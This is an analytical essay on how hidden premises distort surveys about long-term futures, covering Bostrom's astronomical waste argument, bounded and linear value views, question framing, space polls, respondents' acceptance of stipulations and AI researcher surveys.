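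Counting how many people gave each answer avoids some of these problems. In their last experiment, Caviola and colleagues report that 17% to 40% of participants, depending on the comparison, chose the end of the scale that favors averages, and 7% to 16% chose the end that favors totals. They call these people strict averagists and strict totalists, and infer that most people mix the two principles. But choosing an end of the scale meant saying that one option was "much better". Someone who strictly follows the average view could reasonably call an average of 100 only a little better than one of 95, and would then be counted as mixing the two principles.

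## The premise that unused resources are wasted

Nearly all the matter and energy that a future civilization might reach lies outside the solar system. If an AI could use it but left most of it alone, some people would see an enormous loss, while others would see nothing wrong or even be relieved. A researcher who calls the untouched stars "wasted" takes a side before anyone answers. Answers to Tegmark's question about whether life should spread into the cosmos are also hard to interpret, because a yes or a no can rest on very different ideas about what an empty galaxy is worth.

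### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for seeing a loss in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. Written out premise by premise, it runs roughly as follows:

1. An advanced civilization could reach the matter and energy of a vast number of stars.
2. It could use them to support a vast number of lives worth living.
3. Each such life makes the universe better, however many there are already.
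4. Using the stars in this way destroys nothing of comparable value.
5. Therefore, leaving them idle is a loss.

The fourth premise is easy to overlook, because the word "idle" already suggests that the stars are doing nothing worthwhile.

Bostrom estimated the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, which he took to contain about 10¹³ stars. He assumed that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. If simulated minds count as people, the number alive at any one time could be

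10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each simulated person lives for a century, every second of delay means about 10²⁹ fewer lives. Bostrom also gave a figure for biological humans alone. With 10 billion of them around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time, and a second of delay would mean about 10¹⁴ fewer lives.

Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of 10 million years would lose only around 1% of the total, whereas extinction would lose all of it. For someone who adds up lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Later writers often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss if nobody ever settles the stars, rather than the loss from delay. Survey questions can be ambiguous in the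 same way, because "leave the stars alone" may mean for a century or forever. By Bostrom's reasoning, waiting a century would lose almost nothing.

### Ways to reject the conclusion

People can deny that empty galaxies are a loss for at least six reasons.

| Objector | What they deny |
|---|---|
| A skeptic about interstellar travel | That anyone could ever reach the stars |
| A skeptic about digital minds | That computers could support lives at all, so that the larger estimate counts anyone |
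| A follower of Narveson | That creating happy people makes the universe better |
| Someone with a bounded view | That each further life keeps adding as much, however many there are |
| A preservationist | That using the stars destroys nothing of comparable value |
| Someone who wants to leave the choice to successors | That leaving the stars idle *for now* is a loss |

Doubt about digital minds cuts Bostrom's estimate by a factor of 10¹⁵, but the remaining 10¹⁴ lives per second are still more than enough for his argument. The doubt matters more when a questionnaire describes a future full of digital people. A respondent who thinks computers feel nothing will picture a universe of machines in which nobody is conscious, and could reasonably say that the AI wasted the stars by using them this way.

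Narveson's neutrality about making happy people usually belongs to a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. The philosopher William MacAskill rejects that neutrality. According to the review *William MacAskill, What We Owe the Future*, he argues for the total view and then adjusts it for moral uncertainty, so that a new life adds value only if its welfare exceeds a low but positive level. The experiments by Caviola and colleagues suggest that most of the public isn't strictly neutral either. But Bostrom's multiplication requires the 10³⁸th extra happy person to improve the world as much as the first, and someone who thinks the first improves it need not accept that.

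Baum and Owe (2022) set out the preservationist's case in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*. Environmental philosophers such as Holmes Rolston and Tony Milligan find moral value in natural processes even where nothing is alive, partly because those processes created everything that exists, including life on Earth. Some add that imposing Earth's idea of value on other worlds is parochial. On such a view, converting a dead planet into housing is a moral loss even if the residents are delighted with it.

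Baum and Owe doubt that this loss is large enough to justify protecting the whole cosmos. They argue that turning Earth into another dead planet would be almost unthinkable, and that turning dead planets into Earths is therefore clearly good. The comparison is less decisive than they suggest. A preservationist also thinks that killing Earth would be terrible, since it would destroy living things and billions of years of natural history, but this does not settle whether anyone should remake Mars.

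Their own proposal is to preserve Earth and some region around it, and to "radically optimize" everything else by rearranging matter to produce as much moral value as possible. The preserved region could include the entire Milky Way. The universe contains an estimated 10¹¹ to 10¹² galaxies, so this would only slightly reduce the matter available to the optimizers, even if they could reach only a small part of the rest. A survey respondent who wants the AI to protect our galaxy might therefore be a preservationist, or might want the AI to optimize practically everything else.

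Others would leave the stars alone because they fear what would happen there. Someone who gives great weight to suffering may expect a civilization of 10²² star systems to contain a lot of it, however pleasant the average life. In *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, August 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill observe that environmentalists and people focused on suffering might both want most of the cosmos to become "an eternal nature preserve". Both groups would give the same answer in a survey, though only the environmentalists would give it because they value nature.

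A person can also accept all of Bostrom's premises and still want the AI to wait. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the first wave of settlement could capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available to us, perhaps for good. A few people could end up with almost everything if whoever arrives first may keep what they find, and if everyone alive gets an equal share, much of it may go to people who squander it. Our successors might think of something better. Waiting for them would lose little, because galaxies burn out slowly, but it works only if nobody else takes the stars in the meantime. A respondent can't tell from "The AI leaves the rest alone" whether anyone else will take them.

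### Linear and bounded views

How much anyone loses by leaving stars alone depends on how value grows with resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer the most careful classification of views on this. They give human extinction (with no worthy successor) a value of 0, and give a value of 1 to a "best feasible future", one that we would reach only if things went exceptionally well, at about the 99.99th percentile. Any other future F gets its value v from a gamble:

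v(F) = p if F is exactly as good as a probability p of the best feasible future and a probability 1 − p of extinction.

A future is "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5. So if you consider only how good the outcomes are, you should prefer a mostly great future to a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction.

On an *unbounded linear* view, the best achievable value is proportional to the resources used, with no ceiling. The total view is the standard example. We could still affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would reach one 20-billionth of the possible value. Forethought describes the share needed for a mostly great future as "most" of the accessible resources in one passage and "almost all" in another. By the definition above, slightly more than half would be enough if the civilization used it perfectly.

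It probably wouldn't. If r is the share of resources used and q is the quality of the use, with 1 for the best possible use, then on a linear view

V = r · q.

At a quality of 0.8, a civilization needs 62.5% of all resources to reach a value of 0.5. At a quality below 0.5, it can't reach that value even with all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the very best uses of resources are far better than nearly all others, just as the best experiences seem far better than ordinary ones. If so, a universe full of free and happy people living roughly as we do could have a value close to 0. Someone with a linear view should then find a galaxy full of such people almost as wasteful as an empty one. Calling only the empty galaxy "unused" would then obscure the loss in the inhabited one.

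On a *bounded* view, value approaches a ceiling, and the effect of that ceiling depends on what it applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilizations, then anything humanity does changes the total only slightly. Short stretches of a smooth curve are nearly straight, so the view is linear in practice. The same is true if the ceiling applies only to humanity's contribution but is extremely high. A small civilization can come close to the best possible outcome only if the ceiling on humanity's contribution is low.

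Even then, the result depends on how we combine good and bad. Suppose value has a ceiling of 1 and a floor of −1, and that one flourishing star system alone would score 0.5 and one miserable system alone would score −0.5. If we score the good and bad parts separately and then add them, a civilization with 10²² star systems, one of them miserable, gets nearly 1 for its good parts and −0.5 for the bad one. Its total is just below 0.5, so it isn't mostly great. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, the miserable system hardly matters.

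| View | Share of resources needed for a mostly great future |
|---|---|
| Unbounded linear | More than half, in almost exactly the best use |
| Bounded, ceiling on the universe's total value | The same, in practice |
| Bounded, very high ceiling on humanity's contribution | Nearly the same |
| Bounded, low ceiling, good and bad counted separately | Perhaps one star system in 10²², with almost nothing bad anywhere |
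| Bounded, low ceiling, bad subtracted from good first | Perhaps one star system in 10²², even if there is a good deal of bad elsewhere |

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a mostly great future is a narrow target on most plausible views. They consider the last view in the table the only easygoing one, and they don't find it very plausible. On that view, for example, a single utopian star system could make the difference between a worthless universe, with misery and happiness evenly balanced, and a mostly great one.

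In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a participant criticized their classification, arguing that future people will probably be so different from us that we should expect the future to be neutral on average. Moorhouse conceded that the series of essays doesn't discuss futures worse than extinction, but said he and MacAskill had left them out to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures negligible. The omission matters for resources because one of their models treats a future's value as a product of factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each between 0 and 1, so the value can never be negative. But a civilization that spread suffering wildlife across a million planets might well be worse than no civilization at all, and in that case it would be better for each star it left unused.

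The classification also covers only people who can rank every pair of futures, including gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that some reasonable views leave some pairs unranked, and survey respondents may often be unable to rank every pair.

A bigger problem with applying the essay to surveys is that it addresses which views are *plausible*, while an analyst needs to know which views respondents *hold*. The two may well differ. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is about 17 orders of magnitude better than a guaranteed "common-sense utopia", in which 100 billion wonderfully happy people live in and around a restored Earth. Presumably almost everyone would take the utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this intuition motivates a ceiling on value, though they find problems with most ways of imposing one. A respondent unaware of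 those problems can still have a low ceiling in mind.

### An AI that uses 1% of what it can reach

Suppose an AI uses 1% of the reachable resources to build a flourishing civilization and permanently leaves the rest alone. In a survey on whether the AI should expand or leave the rest alone, a respondent picks "leave the rest alone". Below are three ways of valuing the result, where r is the share of resources used and each value is scaled so that the best case is 1.

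| View | Formula | Value at r = 1% | Value at r = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | V = r | 0.01 | 1 |
| Bounded | V = 1 − exp(−r/0.001) | 0.99995 | 1 (almost exactly) |
| Preservationist | V = 1 − r | 0.99 | 0 |

On the linear view, leaving the rest alone gives up 99% of the possible value. On the bounded view, it gives up less than a hundredth of a percent, because the civilization was already halfway to the ceiling after using just 0.07% of the resources. On the preservationist view, it saves nearly everything that matters, and the AI's only mistake was to use the first 1%. (A more realistic preservationist would allow some use near Earth, but would still want expansion to stop.)

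When a respondent chooses "leave the rest alone", an analyst who reports that they would sacrifice most of the future's value is assuming they hold the linear view, and one who reports that they love wilderness is assuming the preservationist view. Neither report fits a respondent with the bounded view, who would see little at stake and may have chosen on a whim or to avoid the trouble of building things.

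The constant 0.001 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If we replace it with 10, the view is still bounded, but using 1% of the resources achieves only about 1.05% of what using all of them would. So we learn little from a respondent's belief in a ceiling unless we also know roughly how high it is.

Two follow-up questions could help distinguish the views. The first is whether the AI should expand if there is no risk. On the linear view it clearly should, on the bounded view it makes almost no difference, and on the preservationist view it should not. The second is whether the AI should expand if there is a 1% risk that doing so destroys everything, including what it has already built. Expanding then has an expected value of 0.99 on both the linear and the bounded view, while not expanding has a value of 0.01 on the linear view and 0.99995 on the bounded view. The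 linear view favors expansion at any risk below 99%, and the bounded view only at a risk below about 1 in 22,000.

But refusing the risky expansion would not prove that someone has a bounded view. As Forethought points out, a person can believe both that value is linear and that taking such gambles is wrong. Or the respondent may simply distrust the AI.

### How the words carry the premise

Bostrom opens his paper with suns "illuminating and heating empty rooms", then mentions "unused energy" and "our great common endowment of negentropy", which is roughly energy in a form that can still do work. These vivid phrases are fine in an essay arguing for a conclusion, but a survey question that used any of them would assume part of that conclusion.

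- *Unused* literally means only that nobody has used something. But we normally say it of things that are for using, such as a spare room or a gym membership. Few people would call a glacier unused.
- *Potential* turns lives that might exist into something that we already have and can lose. A follower of Narveson would deny that anyone loses anything if those lives never begin.
- *Waste* is a verdict. To call energy wasted is to say that it should have gone to something better.
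- *Endowment* suggests a gift, and a gift has a recipient. "Our cosmic endowment" makes the stars ours.

The usual test for a presupposition is whether it remains when the sentence is negated. "Humanity should not spend its cosmic endowment" still implies that humanity has one. So someone who thinks the stars belong to nobody cannot answer yes or no to "Should humanity spend its cosmic endowment?" without seeming to agree that the stars belong to humanity. Anyone who answers yes or no to "Should we let the galaxy's energy go to waste?" also appears to accept that leaving the energy alone would be a waste.

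Other words imply the opposite premise. "Pristine" and "unspoiled" suggest that use would spoil something, and "exploit" sounds more negative than "use". Even "resources" slightly favors use, since a resource is a means to something, so "stars and planets" is better.

Three versions of one question all begin, "In the distant future, an AI that serves humanity can reach a very large number of stars. It has built homes around 1% of these stars, and people live good lives there."

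| Version | Continuation |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "It could build homes around the other 99% too, or it could leave those stars as they are. Which should it do?" |
| Waste-framed | "The energy of the other 99% is going to waste. Should the AI put it to use by building homes there too, or leave it unused?" |
| Preservation-framed | "The other 99% are still in their natural state. Should the AI exploit them by building homes there too, or preserve them?" |

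All three versions state the same facts and give the two choices in the same order, though a researcher would also want to vary the order. Each version should offer the same answers, including "it makes no difference" and "I don't know". In a split-ballot experiment, any systematic gap between the answers to the three versions would come from the wording. Someone who reads that energy "is going to waste" may take it as information that nothing out there is worth protecting, so a gap would not necessarily mean that people are gullible.

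The neutral version is neutral only about whether an unaltered star is a loss. It still presupposes that an AI may decide what happens to the stars, and that no one else lives there or will want them later.

### What the public says about using space

The richest evidence comes from *Public Dialogue on Space* (Gisborne, Mackie and colleagues, 2023), a report on a project that Ipsos ran for the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. In early 2023, 96 people from Wrexham, Glasgow, Leicester and Cornwall attended two day-long workshops, where they heard from specialists and discussed four scenarios set in 2075, with props such as a job board for the Moon. The project was qualitative, so it shows what people think and why, but not how common each view is.

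The participants used the idea of waste in several incompatible ways. Some wanted to give territory in space to whoever could use it, so that valuable land would not be wasted on countries that couldn't extract anything. That is close to Bostrom's sense of the word. Others were talking about money, including a participant in Leicester who was thinking of people who rely on food banks and called space activity "such a waste of money". Some felt that the search for life in the solar system would be a wasted effort if scientists found none. A survey that asked only about "waste in space" could get the same answer from people who want far more activity there and people who want none.

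Some participants rejected ownership altogether because they thought places beyond Earth are not ours to claim. Others thought that owning territory gives countries and companies a reason to invest. Many preferred a compromise they came up with themselves, in which an international body would license the use of a site for a limited period, could revoke the license, and would grant none for places of special scientific value. This suits people who want to leave options to their successors, since it permits use without giving anything away permanently. Respondents can't express this preference when a question offers only "use" or "leave alone".

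The scenarios included landfill on the Moon, which divided people. Some accepted it because nothing lives there and the same rubbish would do more harm on Earth. A participant in Leicester asked, about a barren planet with something valuable on it, "should we not take it to help save Earth?" Others wanted to protect even a lifeless Moon as we protect heritage sites, which sounds like preservationism, and one suggested a Moon heritage organization. But people also worried that the work might alter the tides on Earth, that it would set a precedent for ruining other planets, and that humanity was moving its problems elsewhere instead of solving them. Some wanted to protect the Moon for the sake of future generations, not for its own value. Given this mix of reasons, we can't infer that most participants value untouched rock, even though their final principles include "minimal impact" on planets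 and other celestial bodies.

Distrust also affected the discussions. Gisborne and colleagues found widespread pessimism about human nature, often with references to colonialism and the damage people have done on Earth. Someone who opposes mining on Mars because companies are greedy might feel differently about a trustworthy AI doing the same work.

Polls have larger samples but ask about other things.

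- *Raw materials.* Pew Research Center (2023) asked Americans how much priority to give the search for raw materials in space that people could use on Earth. Some 29% called it a top priority, 46% important but a lower priority, and 18% not too important. Only 6% said it should not be done. The item states a benefit to people on Earth and no cost to the places the materials come from, so a mild preservationist could easily support it.
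- *Human spaceflight.* Edwards-Levy, in *Would you go to the moon?*, reports an Ipsos poll taken just after the launch of the Artemis II mission. By 62% to 34%, US adults said that the benefits of NASA sending people into space are worth the costs.
- *Public funding.* Global Strategy Group's *The Next Fronter* (2026) found broad support among US voters in both parties for government funding of space exploration and development, but reluctance to spend more without a good reason.
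- *Expectations.* Pew Research Center also found that Americans were less confident that people will build colonies on other planets than that space tourism will become routine. That is a forecast, and someone can expect colonies while hoping that nobody builds them.

The most relevant poll comes from an informal series that a blogger ran online with US adults. It found 37% in favor of space colonization and 16% opposed, with nearly half on neither side. The same write-up gives the same figures for terraforming, which means altering other planets so that humans can live on them. The blogger may have copied one pair of numbers by mistake. The polls had samples of 200 to 500 people, and even if the public felt exactly the same about both ideas, the rounded percentages from two separate samples of that size would match only 1 or 2 times in 100. It would be unwise to treat the terraforming result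 as a second finding until someone checks the numbers against the original responses.

Even if both results are right, 37% support for colonization doesn't mean that 37% of people think empty planets are wasted. A supporter may want a refuge in case of disaster on Earth, which a few settlements would provide, and someone with a bounded view could want no more than that. An opponent may be concerned about the planets, the cost, or the colonists' health.

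None of these studies randomly assigned people to a waste-framed or a preservation-framed version of the same question, so their results don't measure how much the wording alone would change people's answers. The studies also didn't include a question about an AI that could use nearly everything within reach and has to decide where to stop.

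## The premise that respondents accept the scenario as described

A researcher who wants to know how far people would let an AI spread among the stars has to ask them to assume a lot, for instance that the AI works as intended and that people around the settled stars live well. Otherwise, respondents will use their own guesses, and their answers will mix what they value with what they expect to happen. Questions about distant futures need more of these assumptions than most, because so much would change at once. To find out whether people think a larger population is better in itself, a researcher has to hold food, space, pollution and happiness fixed, although in real life they all vary with population.

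An analyst who then reports what respondents think of larger populations assumes that they accepted the stipulations. Here is how four people might take the assurance that a civilization of 10 billion has no overpopulation.

| What the respondent does | What the respondent pictures |
|---|---|
| Accepts the stipulation | Ten billion people with all the room they want |
| Ignores it | Today's cities, only fuller |
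| Disbelieves it | Ten billion people getting in each other's way, whatever the researcher says |
| Reinterprets it | Enough food for everyone, but no wilderness left |

Even partial doubt can change an answer. Suppose a follower of the total view compares 1 billion people with 10 billion and gives every billion happy people a value of 1. The larger civilization is worth 10 if the stipulation holds. If it fails, life there is miserable and the larger civilization is worth −10. With a probability q that the stipulation holds, the expected value is

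10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10,

which exceeds 1 only if q is above 0.55. So this person picks the smaller civilization if they give the stipulation no more than an even chance. A follower of the average view is far more sensitive. The two civilizations are equally good if the stipulation holds, so the slightest doubt favors the smaller one. An analyst who overlooked these doubts would conclude that both people dislike large populations as such.

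### One billion people or ten billion

In a 2019 Effective Altruism Forum survey, a researcher working on William MacAskill's planned book about longtermism (roughly, the view that we should give great moral weight to the distant future) asked 403 college-educated Americans to imagine two civilizations. Each lasts a million years, but one has 1 billion people in every generation and the other has 10 billion. The researcher stipulated that the civilizations are identical except in size, that people in both are "equally happy", and that neither has problems with overpopulation, environmental damage or dwindling resources.

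On a scale from 1 (strongly prefer 1 billion) to 7 (strongly prefer 10 billion), the mean answer was 3.56, slightly favoring the smaller civilization. Of the respondents, 125 were indifferent, 74 strongly preferred the smaller civilization, and 34 strongly preferred the larger one. The researcher sorted the reasons given by people with strong preferences, some of whom gave more than one.

| Reasons for 1 billion (74 people) | | Reasons for 10 billion (34 people) | |
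|---|---|---|---|
| More resources | 25 | More happy people | 23 |
| Less crowded | 22 | More ideas and scientific or technological advances | 10 |
| Overpopulation | 10 | More diversity, creativity or culture | 4 |
| Environmental issues | 8 | Better chances of survival and of an even better future | 3 |
| Humans are overrated | 5 | Other | 2 |
| Other | 12 | | |

Most of the reasons people gave for preferring the smaller civilization were problems that the researcher had tried to exclude. If all 74 people gave at least one reason, at least 57 of them mentioned resources, crowding, overpopulation or the environment, because only 17 reasons were about anything else. If those 57 had answered 4 instead of 1, the mean would have been 3.98, so their answers are enough to account for the whole tilt towards the smaller civilization. But nobody knows how they would have answered if they had accepted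 the stipulations, and some might have disliked the larger civilization anyway.

"Overpopulation" and "environmental issues" contradict the question, but some of the other reasons strictly don't. If two civilizations are identical except in size, it is natural to think that they have identical planets, which leaves ten times as much planet for each member of the smaller one. A respondent can believe that nobody in the larger civilization runs short of anything and still like the idea of having more. Stipulating equal happiness makes such differences irrelevant only for people who think happiness is all that matters.

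People who preferred the larger civilization also had trouble with the stipulations. Ten of them cited more ideas and advances, although the two civilizations were supposed to be otherwise identical. They may have got this reason from the survey. Before answering, respondents read two passages of advocacy. The second urged humanity to create as many wonderful lives as possible without sacrificing the quality of existing ones, and argued that a larger population brings more discoveries, technology and culture.

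The second passage favored large populations, so it probably didn't cause the tilt towards the smaller civilization, unless it put people off. The first passage may have pushed respondents towards the smaller civilization, because it named climate change as a threat to humanity's future. When respondents explained whether we can meaningfully affect the world in a thousand years, over half mentioned climate change or the environment. The researcher was then asking them to disregard the environment.

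The passages also make it hard to interpret the respondents' strong agreement (a mean of 5.79 out of 7) that people in the distant future matter just as much as people today. Commenters pointed out that people tend to agree with any positive-sounding survey statement, and suggested also asking about the opposite one. *Older people may place less moral value on the far future* describes surveys that did this, in which 47% to 61% of respondents gave more importance to prioritizing present people than to treating future people as equal, and only 18% to 34% did the reverse. The samples differed, so this comparison doesn't measure the passages' effect. To measure it, a commenter proposed having a randomly chosen control group answer the questions without reading anything first.

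Commenters also offered several readings of the answers about population. One pointed out that "equally happy" leaves the level of happiness open, and that welfare could vary within each civilization. With ten times as many people, the larger civilization would probably contain about ten times as many lives that go terribly wrong, so someone who gives special weight to extreme suffering could prefer the smaller one while accepting every stipulation. The researcher replied that the written reasons didn't suggest this had been much of an issue. That is fair for people with strong preferences, although 12 of their reasons were categorized as "other", and the researcher didn't report the reasons of people with milder preferences. Respondents weren't especially confident about future lives, either. Their mean answer on whether the average person's life will be better in a million years than today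 was 3.97, almost exactly neutral.

The researcher saw the 125 indifferent people as a sign that rejected stipulations can't be the whole explanation. A commenter disagreed, because someone who favors more happy people but still worries about crowding may find that the two considerations cancel out. The indifferent group may therefore include people who hold the total view but didn't fully accept the scenario, as well as people who hold the average view and accepted it as described.

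Another commenter suggested comparing 2 billion people with 3 billion. Both numbers are far below today's population, so neither civilization would sound crowded. Population experiments by Caviola and colleagues lend the suggestion some support, since participants preferred the larger of two equally happy civilizations only when both were small.

Disbelief even affected a statement about hopes. Respondents rated their agreement with a statement that they hope humanity will spread to other solar systems, and 24 strongly disagreed. Eleven of them explained that this is unlikely or impossible, or that humanity won't survive long enough. People can hope for unlikely things, so these respondents seem to have rated whether it will happen.

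### Living forever and having plenty

One way to test a stipulation is to run the same question with and without it. leogao (2026) did this in online polls reported in *My hobby*, first asking US adults whether they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth, assuming they could change their minds at any time. Some 66% said yes, 14% said no and 20% were not sure. In open answers, people worried mostly about overpopulation and inequality, but when leogao stipulated that both problems were solved, the results barely changed. leogao guesses that people object because of a general feeling, not any specific problem.

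Other explanations fit at least as well. Respondents may not have believed that anyone could solve overpopulation in a world where nobody has to die. Or, as a commenter pointed out, they may have thought only about their own choice, and one more immortal person would barely add to overpopulation.

The polls, with 200 to 500 respondents each, were also too small to detect a modest effect. With 200 people per version, the share saying yes could easily differ by up to 9 points through chance alone, and with 500 by up to 6. Only 14% had said no, so if a third of them would have said yes with overpopulation and inequality ruled out, support would have risen by less than 5 points, which polls of this size would probably miss.

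Another stipulation in the same question may have failed for a different reason. The blogger had wanted to tell respondents that they could die at any time, but the polling company objected, so the final wording was only that they could change their minds. Anyone who missed the hint may have pictured an immortality they could not end.

The same series included three questions about abundance. The last column below leaves out everyone who didn't take a side.

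| Scenario | In favor | Opposed | In favor, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works on whatever they like, as much as they like, and lives well, while robots do the rest | 51% | 25% | 67% |
| A similar life of plenty, but the goods appear by magic and nobody else loses anything | 38% | 34% | 53% |
| Everyone makes ten times as much as now, after inflation | 39% | 19% | 67% |

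The blogger had expected more than 80% to favor the first scenario, and suspected that the robots had reminded people of AI taking jobs. The second wording was meant to remove that worry, but support was 13 points lower. With 200 people per version, chance would produce a gap that large only about 1 time in 100. The magic may have made the scenario harder to take seriously. The third wording also had less support than the first, mainly because 42% took no side, compared with 24% for the first. Among people who took a side, it did as well as the first.

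Commenters mostly attributed the opposition to disbelief or side effects. One compared the poll to a phone call offering half-price car insurance. Nearly everyone would like to pay half as much, but most would answer with an annoyed "no" because they assume the offer has a catch.

People imagined conflicting side effects. One commenter thought a tenfold rise in incomes would bring crushing inequality. Another thought it would make no difference if everyone had more money, even though the question said the rise was adjusted for inflation. The same commenter then decided that it would reduce inequality by giving everyone the same amount. Multiplying every income by ten leaves the ratios between incomes unchanged and makes the gaps in dollars ten times as large. If people who care enough to write comments can't agree on what happens in the scenario, ordinary respondents probably didn't all picture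 the same thing.

A third suggestion was that work gives people's lives meaning. This is an objection to the scenario itself. Someone who accepts that robots will do everything unpleasant, and thinks life would be emptier as a result, may have understood the question. But the scenario included a high quality of life, so respondents who consider a sense of purpose part of that would have to set their objection aside to accept the scenario as described.

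The higher support for immortality (66%) than for abundance (51%) doesn't necessarily mean that people want long lives more than easy ones, because the first question was about what the respondent would choose and the second was about whether the world would be better. When leogao asked whether developing the technology for long, healthy lives should be a top priority for humanity, only 35% said yes and 35% said no. This suggests that answers depend on whether the question is about the respondent or humanity, although a person can want something without making it a top priority. Respondents don't always say yes to questions about their own choices either. Only 27% wanted to be frozen after death, and 46% did not, even on the assumption that they could be revived a few decades later and then live forever.

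All these figures are rough. The polling company's terms barred the blogger from naming it, so outsiders can't examine how it recruits people. The blogger weighted the answers to match the US census, but weighting can't correct for how people who answer online polls for small rewards differ from others of the same age and income.

### Whether people can reason within a hypothetical

One commenter on the polls claimed that some people cannot reason hypothetically at all, and leogao responded by asking for a control question that could measure how common the problem is. Another commenter described acquaintances who say no to living forever because they believe nothing can exist forever.

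One of the blogger's own polls described Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a very reliable predictor guesses whether the respondent will take one box or two, and the respondent then chooses. Of those who gave an answer, 46% would take one box, close to the 44% among professional philosophers. The public may have accepted the scenario as fully as the philosophers did, but people who ignored it and picked at random would also have split about evenly.

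Psychologists have better evidence from moral dilemmas. In the *switch* case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the *footbridge* case, the only way to save the five is to push a man in front of the trolley. The experimenter presents these outcomes as certain. *Certain Outcomes, Uncertain Intuitions* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies with 968 participants. The participants substituted their own estimates of how likely the outcomes were, even when the researchers explicitly told them what would happen, and these estimates influenced their moral judgments.

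Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, ran two experiments with dilemmas similar to the switch and footbridge cases. Participants estimated different outcome probabilities in the two dilemmas, and their estimates were associated with their choices. So people who would divert the trolley but not push the man may refuse to push partly because they doubt a human body would stop a trolley. An analyst who attributes the whole difference to a moral rule against pushing relies on the hidden premise that respondents accepted the scenario as described.

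But doubt alone can't explain most refusals. Suppose someone cares only about the number of deaths and thinks that pushing will stop the trolley with probability q. Pushing then leads to 1 + 5(1 − q) expected deaths, and doing nothing leads to 5, so this person would push whenever q is above 0.2. Unless people's doubts are extreme, they probably matter mainly to those who already have qualms about pushing.

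The measured effects of disbelief are modest too. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* reports that participants thought the sacrifice was only moderately likely to save five people. Those who found this outcome more plausible were more willing to sacrifice one person, but the correlations were just 0.18 for moral judgments and 0.22 for choices of action. Differences in belief therefore accounted for about 3% to 5% of the variation in answers. Setting the dilemma in the pandemic made it more realistic but didn't change the answers.

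Such a correlation could also arise because people who find an act repugnant convince themselves that it wouldn't work. But in two other experiments, researchers gave participants information designed to change how likely they thought the outcomes were, and this changed how permissible they found the acts. So beliefs about outcomes do seem to affect moral judgments.

Answers may also depend on whether researchers ask respondents to judge an outcome or to choose it. In *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, some participants read a scenario with facts and context, while others read only the dilemma. The scenario made participants more likely to choose the sacrifice but did not affect whether they called it acceptable. The researchers attribute this to the scenario making the stated consequences more plausible. If the same is true of AI futures, extra detail might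 change which future people would choose without changing which one they call better.

Some apparent disbelief may come from how respondents interpret the word "will". *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* examines whether participants take it to mean a probability of 100%. In everyday speech it often doesn't. People say a train will arrive at nine even though they know it could be late. A respondent who reads that a superintelligent AI "will" keep everyone safe might reasonably take this as a confident forecast and leave some room for error.

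### Asking experts to assume that a technology exists

Surveys of AI researchers use stipulations for a different reason. Some researchers doubt that AI will ever outperform people at everything, but the organizers still want to know what they think would happen if it did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023, the second of which had 2,778 respondents. The surveys define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In one item, respondents are told to assume "for the purpose of this question" that HLMI will at some point exist, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

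The assumption turns the answer into a conditional probability. A researcher who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of ending extremely badly if it does exist, should answer 10%. If they forget the assumption, they will answer 5%. Someone who applies the assumption correctly but thinks the danger is half as great will also answer 5%.

In 2023, the median answer for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%. Grace and colleagues also asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, without asking respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. The median was again 5%, but the mean was 16%. If only HLMI could cause such an outcome, dropping the assumption could not raise the probability. But researchers may think that less capable AI could cause a catastrophe, or that disempowerment needn't be extremely bad. Having to divide 100% among five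 outcomes may also have kept the first set of answers low. The two results therefore don't show whether respondents applied the assumption.

Another group of respondents estimated the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction" or similar disempowerment. This is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the median was 10% and the mean 19%. Perhaps some respondents assumed, without being asked to, that humans would lose control, and estimated only whether this would lead to extinction.

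A further stipulation may have affected the forecasts of when AI will match people. Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" when estimating the arrival of HLMI, but not when estimating the full automation of labor, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 2023 forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but of full automation only by 2116. The gap is strange because machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

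Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. Some respondents may have expected wars or other disasters to hold back science, but they would have to be very pessimistic to account for a gap of 69 years. In a preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) mention that respondents may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption. That seems at least as likely, since people usually call a job automated only when a machine actually does it.

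Even experts who assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists may imagine very different things, because the wording doesn't specify when it arrives, who builds it, or whether it pursues its own goals or works more like a tool. An expert who expects HLMI within a few years can picture something like today's AI industry, while one who considers it nearly impossible has to imagine a world in which they were badly wrong, without being told how.

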